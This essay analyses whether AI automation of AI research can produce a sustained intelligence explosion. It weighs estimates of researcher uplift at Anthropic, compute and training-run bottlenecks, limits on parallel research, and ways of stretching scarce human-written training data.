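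The last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this the uplift is now around 10, but considers substantially higher or lower values plausible. An uplift of 10 would mean that every researcher worked as if they had ten days for each day that passed outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people in large teams slow each other down.

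The result is twice Redwood Research's guess, which was that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of progress. Cotra notes that it fits surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff say. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their work. The average answer in October was about 12 times.

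These answers have risen quickly. An earlier Anthropic report gave a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users, according to wunan, a LessWrong user who did not believe the figures. The figure for Mythos Preview was 4. Greenblatt responded in Redwood Research's analysis that a true uplift of 4 was very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster.

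METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and a survey it published in May (METR, 2026) suggests a reason for caution. Respondents said AI had made them three times faster but had raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. If the same gap applied at Anthropic, a poll answer of 12 would correspond to an uplift of about 6 to 8.

Measurements of single tasks have a similar problem. METR (2026) used an AI model to judge how long tasks in 5,305 coding-agent transcripts would have taken without AI. The seven METR employees who produced the transcripts had saved time by factors of roughly 1.5 to 13. But people give agents the tasks that agents do well, so the gain across a whole job is smaller. Kwa (2026) concluded from the increase in merged code that coding agents were giving Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2 in the second quarter of 2026. The company had better internal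 models by October, but they probably did not raise the uplift to 10 or 12 in a few months unless it was already far above 2. The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is therefore weak support for either number.

### More chips for more experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster than usual, and that assumption may be wrong. On 28 November, Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of research tasks sets a cap on output, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

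pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes the researchers three times as productive and compute stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. Each chip is now worth more to the company, because there are more good ideas to test on it. If the price per chip stays the same however many the company uses, it gains most by tripling its research compute too. That speeds up progress by another factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, making it three times as fast overall.

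Under this formula, AI accounts for 55% of the combined gain (on a logarithmic scale) and the added compute for 45%, whatever the size of the uplift. Tadepalli applies that split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. AI itself then accounts for 44% of the acceleration, the added compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

METR's confidence about training compute does not contradict this, because a company can run more experiments without making its final training runs grow faster. The interviews also provide some evidence for it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes another researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked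 on code".

These remarks describe AI replacing scarce human labour, not chips. Experiments became easier to set up, so people wanted to run more of them, and compute became scarcer relative to everything else.

However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for it. The inference depends first on the cost of chips. A company that needs more research compute must buy it at the market price or take it from training and paying customers, and each additional chip is likely to cost more than the last. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if every doubling of research compute made the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive. If labour and compute are complements, the share stays below 75% even if each doubling makes the next chip four times as expensive.

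Reallocating compute also takes time. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading laboratories did not think about their compute allocation every month. Tadepalli calculates that AI gets 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. That seems too slow for a company that can reassign its existing chips, though new chips take longer to arrive.

Those thresholds are a demanding test for Tadepalli's critics, because they are what it would take to restore AI's share to 80%. The claim that AI's share is *below half* is much easier to overturn, and either of two easily believable conditions would do it. In the same formula, AI's share of the whole acceleration passes 50% once each doubling of research compute raises the price of the next chip by about 15%. If the price stays constant but Anthropic has made only half the adjustment, the share is 57%.

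AI's share also depends on the weights. A weight of 0.9 for labour would put it at 72%. Tadepalli replies that spending is a guide to the weights, and that by Epoch AI's estimates staff cost less than research compute. But this argument could be taken further than Tadepalli takes it. The salary estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues would suggest a weight of only a third for labour, which would reduce AI's share to 27%.

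Some of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, and it would be fair to say that AI caused both gains. Tadepalli's split is more useful for judging bottlenecks, because it separates what came from cognitive labour from what needed more chips. The post also concludes that the split favours regulation restricting research compute.

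The extra compute would also change Cotra's estimate. The table gives the labour uplift needed to make software progress two or three times as fast, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Growth of research compute and its importance | Uplift needed for 2 times | Uplift needed for 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| Usual growth, equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Usual growth, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
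| Usual growth, equal weights, elasticity of 0.71 | 5.2 | 22 |
| Growth increased in step with the uplift | 2 | 3 |

If research compute kept pace with the researchers, an uplift of 2 or 3 would have been enough, which is consistent with Kwa's finding. If it grew only as usual, the uplift must have been much larger. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing how much compute Anthropic's researchers used. In September, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute, and proposed such measurements as a way for the public to follow AI development. A series of these snapshots going back to early 2025 would help settle the question by showing whether research compute grew faster than it had before.

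METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, which also limits what its result implies about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the result rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument that he has seen economists endorse. He explains in a footnote that growth in labour had accelerated but growth in compute had not, so a strict compute bottleneck would have prevented the speed-up. If growth in research compute did accelerate, as Tadepalli suspects, the speed-up could have happened despite a strict bottleneck.

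Even on his own reading, Davidson changes his view of compute only slightly. Everything METR measured is still compatible with a ceiling of about six times the usual pace, which he had earlier considered implausibly low. He thinks compute could well become a limit later, and that progress may slow if new methods only work in ever larger training runs.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

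A company can speed up while its staff and its stock of chips are growing and still slow down as soon as they stop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that AI systems could keep going without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their basic condition is

ε₁ + ε₂ × ε₃ > 1

Each ε (epsilon) is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. ε₁ is how much the yearly improvement in algorithms changes when existing algorithms are 1% better, with all else equal. It is low if ideas get harder to find. ε₃ is how much AI capability rises when algorithms are 1% better, and ε₂ is how much the yearly improvement rises when capability is 1% higher.

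The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a proportion. Once algorithms are 1% better, the yearly improvement must also be 1% larger to keep the growth rate constant, and larger still for growth to accelerate. If ε₁ is 0.4 and ε₃ is 0.5, ε₂ must exceed 1.2, meaning that 1% more capability must raise the yearly improvement by more than 1.2%. A shortage of experiment compute would lower ε₂, since more capable systems would have less compute for testing their ideas. The condition may therefore hold for a while and then fail, which would produce a spurt of growth rather than an explosion.

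Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from the uplift engineers report that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared.

Compounded over 16 points, roughly a year's progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, a productivity gain of 15% per point comes to a 9.4-fold increase, while 9% per point comes to only a fourfold one. At the 15% rate, a company with fixed staff and chips would have to become almost ten times as productive every year to keep progress from slowing down.

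Cunningham and colleagues published these figures in mid-September, seven weeks before METR's report, and saw ample evidence that the return on each point had been rising. A year of doubled progress and a tenfold uplift need not have pushed that return over the threshold, because the points also came faster. Anthropic's new trend adds 29 points in a year, and a return of 15% a point would compound to a 58-fold gain over that many points. If AI had given researchers no help in October 2025, an uplift of 10 a year later would mean a return of about 8% a point, and the staff's figure of 12 would mean about 9%. AI was already helping by then, so the true return was probably lower.

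This calculation is rough because Anthropic's index may not match Epoch AI's point for point, and an average over the year could hide a steep rise in the last few months. Davidson observes that some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example in reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error from a score. If each point now takes less research, the threshold would be lower, but it would have to fall by almost half for a tenfold uplift over 29 points to meet it. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but on these figures it would not compound without more people and more chips.

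The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam had already estimated in late September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That gap is much larger than the one between 9% and 15%, although he draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues. He argues that impressive benchmark gains bring sharply diminishing returns, and that real research is harder than the benchmarks. As ideas get harder to find, developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also saw no sign of a runaway acceleration.

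METR's report weakens that last argument, because anyone who took steady progress on public models as evidence of a weak loop now has to account for the unreleased ones. But METR did not find the runaway process Naam was writing about, and the rest of his case holds up much better. If Cotra is right, Anthropic needed about ten times as much labour to double its progress, which is a sharply diminishing return, and part of that labour went on keeping up with the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If Tadepalli is right, the company needed less labour than that but much more compute, and Naam's point about exponentially growing resources applies directly.

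Davidson's conclusions fall between Cotra's and Naam's. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, because a moderate rise in capability brought such a large rise in research labour. He has raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately, and thinks it "still could go either way". He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without an intelligence explosion.

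## The time that training and experiments take

Even a company with plenty of chips and researchers has to wait for its models to train. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* considers training runs the most significant of the slow processes that might hold back AI research. A run can take three months or more, and nobody has direct evidence of how much of a bottleneck training would become. If each generation of AI built the next and each run took three months, a company could produce only four generations a year, however clever its researchers were.

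### Why more researchers can't shorten a run

Training is a long series of small corrections to a model's parameters. At each step, the chips run the model on a batch of examples, calculate which changes to the parameters would reduce its errors, and apply them. Each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so the steps have to run in order. A million steps of 8 seconds each take about 93 days, and extra researchers can't run later steps before the earlier ones finish.

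Adding chips speeds up training only up to a point. A company can split each batch among more chips to shorten each step, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results. It can also use bigger batches to train in fewer steps, but beyond a certain batch size, the extra examples mostly imply the same correction to the model as the rest, so the number of steps hardly falls.

Researchers have removed a wait of this kind before. An LSTM has to process the words in a passage one after another. During training, a Transformer processes them all at once, so it can make much better use of many chips. This made each training step faster, but the steps still have to run in sequence.

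Experiments can form a similar chain. If each result determines what to test next, ten three-day experiments take 30 days, even at a company with enough chips to run all ten at once. Smaller trial runs finish sooner, but they only help with questions that researchers can answer using small models.

### Avoiding or shortening the next run

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discuss how long training takes in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most of that time goes to *pretraining*, the months-long phase in which a language model acquires most of its abilities by predicting text. A shorter phase called *fine-tuning* then adjusts the model's behaviour or improves particular skills.

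A company can skip pretraining by improving a model it already has. It can write better prompts, fine-tune the model briefly, or build *scaffolding*, which is software that gives the model tools or combines several copies of it. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised performance in a particular area as much as using more than five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. Developers might also find ways to modify parts of a finished model. These methods save time because they avoid a long training run. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that such methods might not sustain progress for long. They also saw signs that fine-tuning was becoming longer and more important, which would make it less useful for saving time.

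If the company does have to train a new model, it can use some of its efficiency gains to finish sooner. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could complete the next run in a third of the time and still give the new model ten times as much effective training compute.

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This is weak evidence that training runs can't get shorter, because developers choose how long they last. A company that waits before starting can use better chips and methods, so a very long run may produce a worse model than one that started later. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months, which the trend would reach around 2027. If methods improved much faster, the best length would be much shorter. But longer runs account for about a third of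 the growth in training compute since 2018. A company that shortened its runs on the same chips would have to make up for the lost compute with better software.

### How much retraining slows an acceleration

Davidson estimated the effect of these delays in a companion note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He asks how many times software must double in quality before it starts improving twice as fast. The lower this number, *N*, the faster progress accelerates. He roughly estimates that *N* is 5 for fully automated research if new methods take effect immediately.

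Retraining raises *N* from 5 to 6. To develop new generations twice as fast, the company has to halve both the time its AI researchers spend finding improvements and the time it spends training. Five doublings of software quality halve the research time. A sixth doubling lets the company train an equally capable model with half the compute, and therefore in half the time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes 20% more software improvement than it would without retraining.

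The slowdown is modest only if *N* is fairly high. In the standard model, *N* = *r*/(*r* − 1), where *r* is the returns to research effort. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, from 1.2 to 1.9, imply an *N* between 6 and about 2. With one added doubling, the acceleration takes 17% longer if *N* is 6, nearly 50% longer if *N* is about 2, and twice as long if *N* is 1.

The calculation also assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as AI takes over more of the research. Davidson used a spreadsheet to model full automation arriving suddenly, while runs were still long. In this scenario, algorithmic efficiency initially doubles about every month, roughly ten times faster than when he wrote. Half the compute goes to research and half to continually training the model.

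New methods make only later training more efficient, so at first the original run still accounts for much of the model's total effective training compute. If that run lasted 100 days, then 60 days later each unit of training compute achieves four times as much as it did originally, but the model's total has grown only 1.6-fold.

The table gives the number of months from full automation until capabilities become infinite. No real system could have infinite capabilities, but the figures help compare how long the explosions last.

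| *N* | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In these scenarios, retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long but does not prevent it. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter beforehand or companies get large gains from improving models they already have.

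Despite the note's title, the spreadsheet assumes that the company can keep training the same model and apply every new method as it goes, rather than train each model from scratch. Some improvements, such as a new network design, would normally mean starting again, so the true delay could be longer. On the other hand, the spreadsheet leaves out gains from scaffolding and other improvements to finished models.

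The estimate of 20% may overstate the delay because it assumes that research and training alternate, whereas researchers can keep looking for improvements while a model trains. But it could also understate the delay because it assumes that halving the compute halves the length of the run. A method that needs half the arithmetic but just as many steps won't halve the run if the chips already spend most of each step waiting for one another. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't divide training among enough chips.

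### What a fixed delay does

Suppose the first run takes three months, or 13 weeks, and each generation of AI halves the length of the next run. The runs take 13 weeks, 6.5 weeks, 3.25 weeks and so on, and together they never reach 26 weeks, however many there are. More generally, if the first run takes a time *T* and each later run takes *k* times as long as the one before, with *k* below 1, the total approaches

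*T* / (1 − *k*)

Eth and Davidson use this sum to argue that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. With a first run of two months, all the runs together take 8 months if each is a quarter shorter than the last, or 20 months if each is a tenth shorter.

Suppose every generation also needs a fixed two weeks to test the finished model, deploy it and prepare the next run.

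| Generations | Weeks if every run takes 13 weeks | Weeks if each run is half as long as the last | Weeks with halving and a two-week delay per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 52 | 24.4 | 32.4 |
| 8 | 104 | 25.9 | 41.9 |
| 13 | 169 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| 26 | 338 | 26.0 | 78.0 |

From the fourth generation on, the delay is longer than the run. The company produces 13 generations in the first year instead of an unlimited number, and then about one every two weeks, which is still far more than four a year. But shorter runs no longer speed up the process, so progress can accelerate only if each generation is a bigger improvement than the last.

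The thirteenth run would last 32 minutes. Shortening runs that much without making the models worse would require a 4,096-fold gain in training efficiency, and making the models better would require a larger gain.

A fixed delay matters less if each generation brings a large improvement. Davidson's definition of an explosion requires a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year. If each generation only doubles effective training compute while halving the length of the run, that gain takes 17 generations and 60 weeks. With the 30-fold efficiency gains in Eth and Davidson's example, five generations are enough, and they take about 29 weeks including the delays. A company could therefore save up improvements and retrain less often.

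These calculations leave out the time needed to find the improvements. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a single 30-fold gain would take about three years.

Some of the delay could be deliberate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally, and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. A two-week evaluation would barely slow today's pace, but it would take up most of the development cycle once training runs lasted only a few days.

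### The limit on working in parallel

Millions of AI researchers might not find improvements much faster than a smaller team could. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the standard growth models leave this limit out. He notes that a factory owner who doubles all the inputs can at least double the output, while two research teams that do the same work produce only one useful set of ideas.

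Economists already allow for some duplication, as Whitfill and Wu do with the exponent λ. But they assume that every doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the effort already is. Enough engineers could then double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. In practice, they would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell therefore proposes that

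usable research effort = min(*R*, *P*)

where *R* is the available research effort and *P* is the amount that people or AI systems can carry out in parallel with their present tools and organisation. *P* can grow. Anthropic's agent teams, for example, let one project make use of more AI labour at once. Suppose that *R* and *P* start out equal, and that *R* then doubles every month while *P* doubles every two months. After six months, the company has 64 times as much research effort but can use only 8 times as much.

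If *P* grows at least as fast as *R*, the usual forecasts are unaffected. If it grows more slowly than *R* but faster than technology itself advances, an explosion still happens, but later. If *P* grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell has no estimate of which case applies to AI and says researchers have barely studied the question. He thinks a shortage of research effort has usually been the tighter limit in the past. If so, historical growth rates are a poor guide to what happens when effort becomes abundant.

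Part of the limit comes from coordination. AI agents have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work, and copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell expects coordination to be much easier for AI systems than for people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and share code and experiment logs immediately. Developers could also make the copies more varied. He thinks the change from human to AI researchers could raise *P* in one large jump, after which *P* might again grow too slowly. Smarter researchers could also speed up AI progress, even if adding more of them had stopped helping.

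Better coordination does not reduce what Trammell calls the *serial depth* of experiments, meaning the computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but finishing any one of them sooner requires faster chips or better methods.

Good predictions can reduce the time a chain of experiments takes, though. With the ten three-day experiments, a company could predict each result and start all ten at once, designing the later ones as if its predictions were correct. After three days, it finds the first wrong prediction, discards the experiments that relied on it and starts again from there. If 80% of its predictions are right, it needs 2.8 rounds on average and finishes in just over 8 days instead of 30, after running about 19 experiments. At 95%, it needs little more than 4 days and about 12 experiments.

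Better judgement would then replace most of the waiting, though it would use some additional compute, which may also be scarce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites evidence that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But the results that change a project's direction are often ones nobody predicted, and a company can't prepare the next experiment for a result it hasn't thought of.

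Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before additional ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The speedrun's history may also provide some evidence about how much of the work could have been done in parallel. A large group of agents could have found the past improvements all at once if they work independently of each other, but would have had to find them in order if each one helped only because of those before it.

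## The supply of human-written training data

Training runs need human-written text as well as chips and time, and AI companies have been enlarging their training sets much faster than people write new text. Forecasters predicted when the text would run out, and the earliest predicted date has arrived.

### The forecast and its deadlines

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text existed and how fast AI developers were using it. They put the stock of high-quality text, such as books, news articles, scientific papers and filtered web pages, at about 9 trillion words, growing by 4–5% a year. The largest training set at the time held about 2 trillion words, and training sets were doubling in size every 16 months. At that rate, one training set would need all the high-quality text within about three years. They concluded that this would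 almost certainly happen before 2027, and expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050.

Training sets reached that size even sooner. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion *tokens* (the words and word fragments that a model processes), or roughly 11 trillion words. Yet AI has kept improving rapidly since. The forecast mainly counted text that people had already vetted, for example through peer review or website users' votes. Developers have since become much better at using software to pick useful text out of ordinary web pages.

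Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast in 2024, putting the stock of text on the public web at about 400 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repeated use. That is some thirty times their earlier figure for high-quality text. They expected developers to be using all of it by a date between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Developers often train a model on more text than its size calls for, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. If they did this with frontier models, the text would run out about a year earlier.

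The new deadline is harder to check because several leading companies keep the size of their training sets secret. Epoch AI estimates that language training sets grow 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, they would go from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 400 trillion around the end of 2026.

AI companies are looking for more good text. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are bulk-buying used books") reported in July 2026 that single orders ranged from 1,000 to a million books and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. A million books of 100,000 words each would add less than 1% to Llama 3's training text, so the buyers presumably want quality. The shortage is worse in some languages than in others. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national training datasets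 by 2028. Buying books and building datasets are ways to get more human text, but they don't show how well developers could manage with less.

### Using the same text again

The simplest way to manage with less is to train on the same text several times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of a repeated token as

η = (*U*ₑ − *U*) / (*D* − *U*)

*U* is the number of different tokens in the training set, and *D* is the total number the model processes, including repeats. *U*ₑ is the amount of fresh text that would have produced the same loss in one pass. If a model makes four passes over 1 billion tokens and does as well as it would have on 3 billion fresh ones, the 3 billion repeated tokens were worth 2 billion fresh ones, so η (eta) is two-thirds.

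A second pass turned out to be worth 87–102% as much as fresh text. The value then fell, and the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after about

2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24

passes, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model. In the measurements, this came to four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and about ten passes at 300. Ten passes with η at one half are worth five and a half passes' worth of fresh text, and five passes are worth three. Repetition can therefore stretch a fixed collection of text about three- to fivefold before most of its value is gone.

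After that, further repetition does harm. Models start to memorise the training text and get worse at predicting new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the damage grows faster than the number of repeats, and that it is worse for large models and small collections of text. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. With a standard training method, a company that has run out of fresh text can't keep improving its models just by making them bigger and training them for longer.

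### More computing power for each word

Other methods allow much more training on the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens of web text if computing power were unlimited. As in earlier work, models trained in the standard way eventually got worse as they were made larger or the text was repeated more often.

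They first increased *weight decay*, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so makes it less likely to memorise details. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Then they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. This technique, called *ensembling*, helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

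The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the estimated limit of what larger models and larger ensembles can achieve together. That estimate extrapolates to infinitely many infinitely large models, so no company could get the full gain in practice. But the method also worked in an ordinary training run. When the researchers trained an existing model further on mathematical text, an ensemble that used 4 billion tokens several times over beat the usual method with 73 billion. They also trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took far less computation to run.

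The NanoGPT speedrun has a counterpart that fixes the amount of text instead of the number of chips. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion. The ensemble needed only a tenth of the text, but it had 18 billion parameters in total, 3,600 times the 5 million that the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives for 100 million tokens.

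Some reported savings in data shrink when researchers improve the baseline. Standard language models predict text from left to right, while *diffusion* models learn to fill in words hidden at random. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that diffusion models overtake standard ones when text is limited and both train on it many times. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that with 100 million tokens, diffusion models kept improving for 500 passes over the data and standard models for only 50. But both kinds of model had probably been trained with too little weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced the gap at the usual setting, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the standard model. With much stronger weight decay, the standard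 model had a slightly lower loss than the diffusion model, 3.42 compared with 3.48.

Xu and colleagues found that training standard models on both the original text and copies with some words hidden still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They suggest that hiding words stops a model from relying on accidental details of a passage, such as a rare name, to remember what comes next.

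### Text written by models

AI systems can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024. At that rate, a year's output would be more than three times the size of Llama 3's training text. It is less clear whether models can learn anything useful from such text.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia, then trained a smaller model on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The smaller model's loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as training on 1.48 times as much human text. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text raised this multiple to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of the document leads to the next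 raised it to 1.80.

Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting. Meta had already trained it on far more human text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of the gain could have come from that earlier text. The researchers ran further tests and don't think this explains the whole gain, but they lacked the resources to train a capable rewriter on the 200 million tokens alone.

The main objection to training on generated text is *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a training set for the next model, and repeated the process. Rare words and facts disappeared first, because each model slightly over-produced whatever was common in its training text, and the errors then built up. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The decline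 was much milder when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in every generation.

That last result points to the usual reply, which is that companies have no reason to throw the human text away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the training data in every generation with adding the new data to everything that came before. In a simple statistical model, replacing it makes the error after *n* generations *n* times as large as after the first. Adding to it multiplies the error by

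1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error is 10 times as large with replacement and 1.55 times as large without. Small language models behaved in a similar way, with loss rising when generated text replaced the original data but not when the researchers kept both.

The reply is convincing about collapse, because companies can keep using old human text. But a growing share of the web is machine-written. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports signs of AI generation on one in three new pages. New human writing, including anything about recent events, will be harder to identify. Avoiding collapse is also much easier than replacing human text. Kim's experiments come closer to showing that generated text can replace some human text, but the savings were less than twofold.

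| Method | Human text used (tokens) | Equivalent amount of human text |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding words (Xu and colleagues) | 200–400 million | 1.3 times as much |
| Rewriting documents (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 200 million | 1.48–1.80 times |
| Weight decay and ensembles (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 200 million | 5.17 times (estimated limit) |
| Ensemble of large models (qlabs.sh) | 100 million | 10 times |
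| Ensemble with further training on mathematics (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 4 billion | 17.5 times |

These savings are real, but the experiments were tiny. Most used 200 million tokens, and Llama 3 trained on 75,000 times as much text. Kim's team extrapolates that the savings from ensembles would persist with larger datasets, but nobody has published a test near the scale of frontier models. Each method also provides a gain only once. If training sets kept growing 3.7-fold a year, a tenfold saving would offset less than two years of growth.

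All of these methods use computing power in place of text. That is a good trade for a company whose computing power is growing quickly, and Kim's team cites estimates that compute for pretraining grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. It is a much worse trade in a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips stays fixed and each additional pass, rewrite or ensemble member would take chips away from experiments.

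### Tasks with checkable answers

Developers can also train models on problems instead of text. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model makes many attempts at a problem and a program checks each result, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the correct one or running the code the model wrote. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, and the model can discover methods that its training text didn't contain.

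AI systems for narrow fields had already succeeded without human examples. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to prove theorems from computer-generated examples. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek extended this approach to a general language model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason by having its answers checked, without human-written solutions. Its score on a demanding American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

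But R1-Zero began as a model that DeepSeek had trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, and it could not have learned this way from nothing. If every attempt at a problem fails, the program gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, but one that solves it 0.01% of the time has only a 0.6% chance. Models become able to succeed sometimes through pretraining on human text.

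This workaround has replaced human solutions in mathematics and programming, but the models are still built on human-written text. It also requires a supply of suitable problems and a reliable way to check the answers.

### Better data or better algorithms

How much a data shortage matters also depends on where past progress came from. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to over 200 language models and arrived at the familiar estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues note that Ho's team argued that most of this progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data. If that is right, better algorithms will automatically ease a shortage of text.

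Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disputes this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters usually call any improvement that compute can't explain "algorithmic", and Millidge thinks much of it comes from better data. The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to a larger training set that more closely matches the skills people test. Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data to see which matters more.

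*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment much like this one. The researchers took a publicly available model design and dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models using combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7.

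If the two gains were fully independent, together they should have given a factor of 44. The measured combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so their compute savings seem to overlap a good deal. The tests may also favour data, since a carefully filtered training set has a lot of the kind of text that helps with quiz questions. According to the article, the result might not hold for large models, which have room to learn from worse text and depend on newer designs to train at all.

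Ho has since moved much closer to Millidge's view. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that most progress in AI software might be due to better data, and that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. One reason for hesitation is that some studies that try to exclude models trained on AI-generated text still find very fast progress.

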